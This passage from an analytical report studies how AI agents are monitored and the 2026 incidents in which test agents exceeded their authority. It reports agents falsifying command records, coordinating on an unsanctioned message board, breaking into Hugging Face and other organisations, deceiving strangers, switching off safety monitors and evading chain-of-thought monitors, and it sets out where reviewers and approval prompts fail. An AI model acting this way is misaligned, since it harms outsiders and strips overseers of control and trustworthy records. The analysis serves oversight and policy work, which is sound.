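The simplest form of monitoring is a log, a record of what the agent did. The hypothetical firm's log would list every email its invoice agent sent and every change it made to the ledger. It might also include the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do next. Logs are cheap, but they don't prevent unsanctioned actions, and somebody has to read them. Logs also need protection from the agent. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, report that agents in the Hugging Face incident developed ways to falsify the records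 of their own commands, and that about 7 per cent of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. Lu and Bengio suggest sending a copy of everything the agent does through a one-way channel to storage that the agent cannot reach.

An automated reviewer is software, usually another AI model, that reads an agent's work and flags or blocks whatever looks wrong. OpenAI's internal monitors read the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions, so they can catch a bad plan before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier in Claude Code reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not its reasoning, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic considers the two designs complementary, since a reviewer that reads the reasoning can catch an agent whose actions look harmless, and one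 that ignores the reasoning can catch an agent that hides it.

An approval prompt makes a person the reviewer. In principle this is the strictest form of monitoring, but it works only if the person reads the request.

Four measures show how good any of these arrangements is:

- *Coverage* is the share of the agent's actions that anyone or anything reviews. Anthropic's classifier, for example, skips edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review those later and undo them.
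- *Share caught* is the proportion of the unsanctioned actions under review that the reviewer flags.
- *False alarms* are permitted actions that the reviewer flags by mistake.
- *Delay* is the time between the action and the moment when somebody who could stop the agent learns of it.

Weakness on one measure can offset strength on another. A reviewer that catches 90 per cent of the unsanctioned actions it sees, but sees only half of the agent's work, catches 45 per cent overall. Even a reviewer that catches everything can be too late to prevent harm. The Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's database in about nine seconds, so only a check before the deletion could have saved it. The Decoder reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack carried out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. At that rate, they would have carried out almost 150 actions before an alert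 sent half an hour after the start.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions in a month, and 100 of them are unsanctioned. An automated reviewer checks every action, catches 90 per cent of the unsanctioned ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It catches 90 unsanctioned actions and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 sanctioned ones. Staff receive 10,089 alerts, of which about one in 112 is real.

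If each alert takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes about 336 hours a month, which is full-time work for two people. They will spend nearly all of that time confirming that nothing is wrong. A new employee has a 41 per cent chance of finding that the first 100 alerts they check are all false. Someone who closed every alert unread would be right 99 per cent of the time.

Even diligent staff can get into the habit of skipping alerts, because each false alarm is a small piece of evidence that alerts don't matter, just as each safe return of the shuttle was evidence that O-ring erosion didn't matter. If the reviewer still flags 90 of the company's 100 unsanctioned actions but staff eventually check only one alert in five, the company catches 18.

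Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more unsanctioned actions. If the reviewer caught all 100 unsanctioned actions, one alert in 101 would be real. If it still caught 90 but wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of permitted actions, there would be 1,090 alerts, and one in 12 would be real. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters makes a related point about chain-of-thought monitoring, that being able to detect misconduct in one agent's record is different from raising useful alerts across millions of records.

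Anthropic has published its classifier's false-alarm rate, measured on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and its miss rate, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The classifier first applies a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check that reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. The table applies Anthropic's rates to the same million actions.

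| Reviewer | Unsanctioned actions missed | Permitted actions wrongly flagged | Total alerts | Real alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The invented reviewer | 10% | 1% | 10,089 | 90 (1 in 112) |
| Anthropic's quick filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | About 85,100 | 93 (1 in 911) |
| Both of Anthropic's stages | 17% | 0.4% | About 4,080 | 83 (1 in 49) |

The second stage discards about ten real catches along with some 81,000 false alarms, which most companies would consider worthwhile. The 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent.

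Anthropic also spares people most of the remaining false alarms. When the classifier blocks an action, it normally tells the agent to find a safer way instead of alerting the user, so after a false alarm the agent usually just has to try again. This seems a sensible way to reduce alerts, but it can leave the deployer less informed. An agent might attempt something forbidden every day without anyone at the company knowing, unless someone reads the record of blocked actions.

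The share caught also depends heavily on what the reviewer has to judge. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of plainly dangerous commands and, after improvements, 93 per cent of a set of artificial attacks. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, the classifier missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. That test was meant to be hard, so the figure does not estimate everyday performance. But many unsanctioned actions begin with an ambiguous request, as when the invoice agent deletes the invoices it was supposed to "clear".

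In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Better detection of harm would not fix such errors. Whether an action is unsanctioned depends on what the operator permitted, and a reviewer often has only a sentence or two to work that out from.

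### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, though it gave the figure as 93 per cent in an earlier post. Most requests are for safe, routine commands and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they are evidently willing to refuse when a request requires thought.

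Many users no longer see some or all of the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. By June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to permit almost anything.

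An experiment gives better evidence of how carefully people read permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including all but six of the 143 that testers refused.

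The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers working with their own files. The decline over a session may also be partly because testers who click quickly get through more prompts and so account for more of the later responses. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was about to replace the prompts. Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large for these problems alone to explain. The prompts probably catch far fewer bad actions than a company would assume from a policy that "a person approves every command".

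CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a summary of Anthropic research, reports that experienced users let the agent act without asking for approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. The share of sessions that run without approval prompts rises from roughly 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among the most experienced. Experienced users have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise the writing of a long document, but it doesn't prevent an irreversible action that takes nine seconds.

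### What OpenAI noticed before Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented test of monitoring so far. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

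OpenAI had several chances to notice the agents' unsanctioned actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and their first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.

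On 4 July the agents' activity caused the service hosting their messages to fail. The security team opened an incident the next day and removed exposed credentials. It later rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the incident did not know what the messages between agents meant. By 8 July the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

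Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on 20 July, after an alert the day before about unusual activity in its systems. It said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers nine days after the first break-in, 23 days after the June alert and at least seven weeks after its own team had seen an early form of the behaviour. During the nine days OpenAI failed to detect the problem, but in the earlier weeks people there had detected part of it. They either misjudged it or did not tell those who needed to know, much as the supplier and the regulator failed to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse.

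The response to the June alert is understandable, because someone who receives many alerts will usually be right to let the work continue. OpenAI says some early signals should have prompted a faster response, but acknowledges that it is judging with hindsight. The July repair is harder to excuse, because OpenAI fixed the service and restarted the tests without understanding why agents had overwhelmed it. Within days, the agents had found another way through. NASA made a similar mistake when it changed the putty in the space shuttle's booster joints without redesigning the joints themselves.

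### The other tests of 2026

Other organisations found similar problems in their tests that summer. The table compares the three best-documented cases, using dates from OpenAI and from Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

| Who ran or commissioned the tests | What the agents did | When the organisation noticed | When it told the public |
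| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, and some reached accounts on other services | It saw early signs in late May and identified the attack on 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Agents using different Claude models broke into three organisations | In a later review of past tests | 30 July |
| AISI | An agent contacted real people under false identities and pressed one of them to accept harmful code | After the agents had already dealt with outsiders | 4 August |

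The cases differ in how much the agents exceeded their authority. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, but deceiving strangers was not part of the assignment. Mondaq notes that AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Meta has also confirmed a breach during testing, and in September OpenAI reported that its agents had got into Australian and American government databases.

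In all three cases in the table, outsiders were affected before anyone intervened. Anthropic did not notice its breaches as they happened. It found them only because it had kept records it could review later, after the three organisations concerned had already been affected. Still, being able to review them later is an advantage of logs over approval prompts, which leave little to review if the person clicks too quickly.

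Someone reading the records in time might have had plenty of warning. OpenAI quotes one agent that described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its chain of thought and then carried on. Lu and Bengio report that in Anthropic's tests an older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. A reviewer of reasoning is supposed to find such passages, though they don't prove what a model will do.

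### What OpenAI admitted and promised

In July, OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its largest training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but the company admits they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Those evaluations tested how well a model could hack, so monitoring was missing in one of the places where it mattered most. The agents lacked the standing instructions and automatic checks that OpenAI applies to its products. The company also admits to weaknesses in how staff responded to early warnings and passed them on.

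OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring during reinforcement learning and evaluations of any tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face incident. For its more advanced Astra-class models, it requires this monitoring during all use with tools. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets a broader goal of monitoring every workload that connects a model to tools. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts.

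If those staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This may be the most important change, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on the eve of the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to stop. Under such a rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have had to show that the agents' behaviour was harmless before letting the test continue.

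The rule will be hard to sustain if false alarms are common. If nine in ten severe alerts were false, staff would repeatedly halt expensive work for nothing, and they would feel some pressure to find a reason within half an hour to call the next one false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert, which would remove some of that discretion.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company says it improved its monitor's ability to recognise these kinds of behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation". A monitor adjusted to one incident ought to catch that incident, so the claim is limited evidence of how well it would do on the next one. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than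 the one in June.

In October, OpenAI reported that agents had switched off or removed monitoring during ordinary coding work (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). Monitoring coverage can therefore shrink without anyone at the company deciding to reduce it. OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors when instructed to in tests, though it says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

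### How long the public waits

Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents caused harm their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that by 30 October 2026 the ledger listed 59 incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first action in an incident to its disclosure was 70 days. The root cause was fully public in only 24 per cent of cases, and the exact model and version in 12 per cent.

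Manifold benefits if customers think that agents are dangerous and developers secretive, and it decided which details a full disclosure should contain. The 70-day figure also depends on when an incident is considered to begin. The Hugging Face disclosure happens to have taken exactly 70 days from the first message between OpenAI's agents on 12 May, but only ten from the break-in on 11 July. Either starting date is defensible, but a company that wanted to look prompt would choose the later one.

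A more basic limitation is that the ledger includes only incidents that have become public, which probably makes the median too low. It omits incidents that companies are still investigating or have decided to keep quiet, and there may be many of these. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, which is more than the company has disclosed publicly.

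A disclosure time of seventy days does not show how long detection took. The deployer might have taken 69 days to notice the action and one day to disclose it, or the reverse. The ledger's figures on root causes are therefore perhaps more informative than its median. If three-quarters of disclosures leave out part of the cause, other deployers cannot tell whether their own agents have the same weakness, however quickly the disclosures are made.

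### From tests to products

The summer's incidents do not show how often agents misbehave in products. The tests deliberately relaxed or removed safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and OpenAI let some agents work far longer on a problem than its products allow. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Customers seldom have an agent work that long on a task that may be impossible.

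To measure the difference, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in products. It found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than a hundredth of its previous level. In preliminary experiments, its automatic reviewer for coding agents would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that the company checked. These are OpenAI's own early results, and the word "could" suggests that the reduction was not always so large, but it would be surprising if safeguards made no difference. Even after a hundredfold reduction, there could still be many incidents if customers run agents a hundred times as often as testers do.

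Deployers probably monitor their agents less than developers do. OpenAI has security staff on call at all hours and researchers who study how models misbehave, and its agents still got past its monitoring. The firm with the invoice agent might have one person who looks at the logs when a customer complains. The Indian Express reports that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology and are generally sceptical of talk about losing control of AI, now acknowledge that companies have applied basic controls less well than the two had expected.

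Deployers seem more confident than they should be. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26 per cent thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey described in Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure*, 82 per cent of organisations had unknown agents running on their systems, while 68 per cent of respondents said they were highly confident they could see their agents. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least half had both unknown agents and high confidence. Some may have become confident because they had just found those agents. Companies that sell monitoring or security products were behind both surveys, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

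Ordinary deployers may notice some problems sooner, because operators tend to find out when an agent damages their own property. The founder whose database Replit's agent deleted found out without a monitor, and so did the journalist whose agent bought expensive eggs. It is much harder to notice an agent that quietly reads files it should not, or one that harms somebody else. Hugging Face knew it had an intruder before OpenAI knew that its agents were the intruders. A small deployer in OpenAI's position might never have learned that its agents were responsible.

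### Whether those responsible know and carry on

The second test of normality is whether the responsible company knows about unsanctioned actions and continues unchanged. Anthropic's breaches do not meet this test, because the company learned of them only afterwards and then disclosed them.

OpenAI came much closer between late May and early July. Some of its employees knew that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission, and the work went on. But this knowledge was scattered, and the people who restarted the tests in July apparently did not have all of it. Whether a company "knows" something that only one of its teams has seen depends partly on how the word is defined. The difference between scattered knowledge and indifference may matter a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but it matters less for predicting the next incident, since scattered knowledge did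 not stop the agents and indifference would not have either.

After 20 July the company clearly knew, and it responded by pausing some training, extending its monitoring and changing the rules for responding to alerts. On the public evidence, the developers do not meet the second test, though OpenAI nearly did for about six weeks.

Little is known about whether deployers notice unsanctioned actions. In the Harris Poll survey, most CIOs said they had come across an agent that broke the rules or fell short of expectations, so many companies know that such things happen, but there is little evidence about what they did next. Users who turn off approval prompts are accepting a general risk rather than knowingly allowing particular unsanctioned actions, but they are then less likely to find out about any.

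Better monitoring will make the test easier to apply, because a company whose monitoring alerts a responsible person within 30 minutes can no longer say it did not know. If it keeps running agents that continue to overstep, it will be doing so by choice.

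## Whether commercial pressure wears down safety standards

A company may keep running agents that overstep because it would lose too much if it were the only one to stop. Economists describe this kind of trap with a simple game, which also suggests some ways out of it.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to rush. A careful company finishes its safety checks before it trains or releases a model. The numbers below are illustrative and stand for everything a company cares about, including profit and its share of any harm.

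| | B is careful | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies.

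If rushing always brings a penalty of 2, both companies do better by being careful. A company then gets 3 by being careful and 2 by rushing if its competitor is careful, and 1 by being careful and 0 by rushing if its competitor rushes. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if it were certain. But if a regulator catches only 40 per cent of rushing, a penalty of 2 averages 0.8, and companies still do better by rushing.

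A reward for being careful would work in the same way if it were worth more than 1. Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes such rewards exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", but accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

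Companies also make this choice many times, so a competitor can retaliate. Suppose each company is careful until the other rushes, and then rushes for good, and that each values a round at 60 per cent of the round before it. If A rushes, it gains 1 point today and loses 1 point in every later round. Those later losses are equivalent to losing 1.5 points today, so A stays careful. But if B takes two rounds to notice, A gains 1.6 points and loses only 0.9, so A does better by rushing. An agreement between competitors therefore depends on how quickly they can detect cheating.

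The real situation may be less bleak than a prisoner's dilemma. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the outcome depends on the gap between two competitors, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one version, both sides would rather pause, but each fears that the other won't. The game above becomes this version if a company that rushes alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because a rushed model is likely to cause an expensive accident. Each company would then be careful if it trusted the other to be careful, so reliable inspection might be enough without any penalty.

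### Evidence of pressure

The sums at stake have grown quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says both companies are trying to dominate the market before public share sales that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that falls behind could therefore lose a lot of money, but this isn't evidence that any company has lowered its safety standards, and the same revenue pays for safety research.

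Employees have given more direct evidence. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone. The signatories have seen this pressure firsthand, though their employers were not really opposed to the statement. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Companies that deploy AI also put pressure on their own staff, as Amazon did by setting a target for the use of its AI coding tool.

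The best example of a company weakening a written safety standard is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing increasingly dangerous models. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

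Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Lawfare quotes the company as saying it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a leading company has more influence over other developers' practices.

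This reasoning is coherent, and it matches the game, where a player who is careful alone scores 1. But it makes Anthropic's standard depend on its competitors' behaviour, and a company in a close race, where the old pledge would have been most useful, can nearly always find a less careful competitor.

### The work that companies stopped

Several companies halted some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, so commercial pressure does not always win. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources into safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 18 August 2026). The pause in training GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, lasted a little more than two weeks, according to the Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it added safeguards,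 and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The first customers got Astra on 3 September.

Anthropic also stopped some work after discovering break-ins by its own models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations run by outside firms and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards.

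OpenAI paused a second time after 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The pause covered training and much of the internal use of its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and some succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

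OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems and barred internet access, but the public learned of the restart only on 23 October.

Barkett and colleagues recommend a stricter arrangement, in which a company needs positive evidence of safety before it advances, and the people who can halt the work are independent of those who want to ship. OpenAI partly met the first condition by attacking its own systems before restarting, but it did not meet the second because it decided for itself when the evidence was good enough.

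The decision most relevant to unsanctioned actions was about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company was shelving the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This suggests that OpenAI had not come to regard such behaviour as normal.

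Even so, the two training pauses and Anthropic's measures were short and came after something had gone wrong. They show that an embarrassing incident can outweigh commercial pressure for a few weeks. The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on a test result before customers had the model.

### Learning or drift

Barkett and colleagues offer a test for whether an organisation is learning or drifting. A company that is learning changes its safety policies when it gets new safety information. A company that is drifting changes them when competitors act, its rules become more permissive, and its provisions for matching competitors become entrenched. Barkett and colleagues call the test only a "partial discriminator". The table applies it to the decisions described above.

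| Date in 2026 | Decision | What came before | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Competitors' progress, which Anthropic gave as a reason | Drift |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses some training | The Hugging Face break-in | Learning |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | New safeguards, and several weeks of delay | Undecided |
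| 31 August (announced) | Anthropic halts some evaluations and training | Its discovery of three break-ins by its models | Learning |
| After 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and much internal use | A model's unauthorised internet access | Learning |
| Late September (reported) | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which the model exceeded its scope | Learning |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | Repairs, and 11 days of delay | Undecided |

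The restarts are hard to classify because repairs and competitive pressure are both reasons to restart. OpenAI may have resumed on 1 October because its systems were ready, or because competitive pressure led it to judge them ready. Its internal records might show which. The date doesn't settle the question, because leading companies release models so often that almost any decision falls close to a competitor's release.

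Some of the "learning" results are also uncertain. The Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI new safety information, but it also brought investigations and bad publicity to a company that hoped to sell shares. A pause would have made sense for either reason. The test also assumes that competition lowers standards, but it doesn't always. When Amodei promised to admit independent evaluators in September, Altman made the same promise that day, tightening OpenAI's standards in response to a competitor.

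Even the February result, which looks like the clearest, counts as drift only under some definitions. It meets Barkett and colleagues' test, because competition prompted the change and the rule became weaker. But the order of events differed from NASA's, where the damage came first and the looser limits followed. Anthropic changed its pledge openly, gave its reasons and, as far as is publicly known, had not already broken it. This looks more like a deliberate decision to accept a risk than a gradual loss of the ability to see one. I doubt that calling it something other than drift makes the change any safer, but the distinction affects the remedy, because a company that has knowingly relaxed a rule under pressure may restore it if the pressure eases.

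### The case for slowing down together

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, is meant to ease the pressure on everyone at once. Its signatories, who Willison says include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves.

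Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support. The request is modest, since they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It also fits the game, because if each company would be careful only when it could check on the others, somebody has to build the means of checking before an agreement is possible.

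Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that companies must now improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face break-in showed what a misaligned group of agents will attempt. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but he gives no calculation for this forecast.

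Amodei's plan begins with independent evaluators inside each company. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue throughout, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not learn much about controlling agents from the weak models of the time. They can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

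### Objections to a slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If companies can hold back a model whenever it needs more work, they may not need an agreement to slow down.

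OpenAI's experience gives this objection some support. It paused in August, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* still counted it afterwards among the two companies that dominate the field, so a company that pauses alone for a few weeks evidently loses less than the game suggests. But Amodei wants a delay of a year or two, and a company that stopped alone for that long could lose its customers and many of its researchers.

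President Trump objected on behalf of the country. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If that is true, the reward for rushing alone in the game is enormous, and hardly any agreement would be worth the risk of being cheated. Trump's worry about China is partly reasonable, since an American law would not bind Chinese companies. But he assumes that the winner would control the AI it built, which is disputed. His refusal has not prevented all cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents.

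Any such agreement would be difficult to verify. The New Indian Express compares it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. A data centre training a more powerful model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but China would have to admit them too.

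Other critics distrust the people making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself and observes that Anthropic is currently winning. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) finds the promise to admit evaluators credible because it costs Anthropic money and reduces its secrecy, but points out that the later steps would also restrain its competitors. Amodei may still be right, but his interest in the outcome is a good reason to let somebody else set the limits.

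American competition law is an obstacle even for companies that agree to slow down. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of such cases may deter even joint safety testing. Altman replied to Amodei that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. He is right about evaluators and monitoring, which a company can introduce alone, but a shared limit on the pace of development requires an agreement between competitors, which courts could find unlawful.

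A slowdown may be more than is needed to prevent unsanctioned actions. Il Foglio questions whether stopping an agent from escaping a badly configured test environment requires a global agreement, and suggests secure testing, least privilege, prompt reporting and full liability instead. The Indian Express says the case for slowing down would be much stronger if agents began to defeat serious attempts to control them. The July break-in was poor evidence of that, because OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. The September exercise is more worrying, because agents found ways out of systems that OpenAI had been strengthening for two months. But OpenAI fixed those flaws in days, so the exercise also shows that a short pause can achieve a lot.

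### Whether standards have shifted

Anthropic's February revision counts as a shift under the third test of normality, which concerns written rules and working habits, because the company may now continue developing models in circumstances where its pledge had required it to stop. But permitting further development is different from permitting agents to exceed their authority. OpenAI's written rules for agents have become stricter since July, with more monitoring and a duty to pause work when staff cannot explain a serious alert.

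Companies can also fail to do what they promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised. He also says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and kept another as its real policy. Evaluators still have more access than they had in the spring, so the first complaint is that the companies fell short of a new promise, not that they abandoned an old standard. Still, such gaps suggest that a company's published rules are an unreliable guide to what it will do when following them would hurt its business.

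The change in working habits is clearer among people who use agents. Many Claude Code users, for example, no longer approve each action. Convenience probably explains this better than competition.

Developers have therefore kept to their standard for unsanctioned actions so far, despite considerable pressure. GPT-6.1 Astra will be a good test of whether they continue to. The standard will have held if OpenAI accepts an expensive delay and releases the model after showing that it stays within its authorised scope. Releasing it with the same fault because a competitor has moved ahead would clearly be drift.

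## Training agents to stay in scope and limiting what they can do

There are two ways to prevent unsanctioned actions. Developers can train a model to be less inclined to exceed its authority, and GPT-6.1 Astra seems to need such training. Developers and deployers can also limit an agent so that forbidden actions are impossible or reversible.

### Whether newer models overstep less

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office settings and found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. These included making unauthorised transactions, losing data and getting around controls. Astra also resisted prompt injection better.

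The UK's AISI published a much less reassuring result on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI gave several OpenAI models a cybersecurity evaluation and recorded whether they attacked anything outside it. Language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt.

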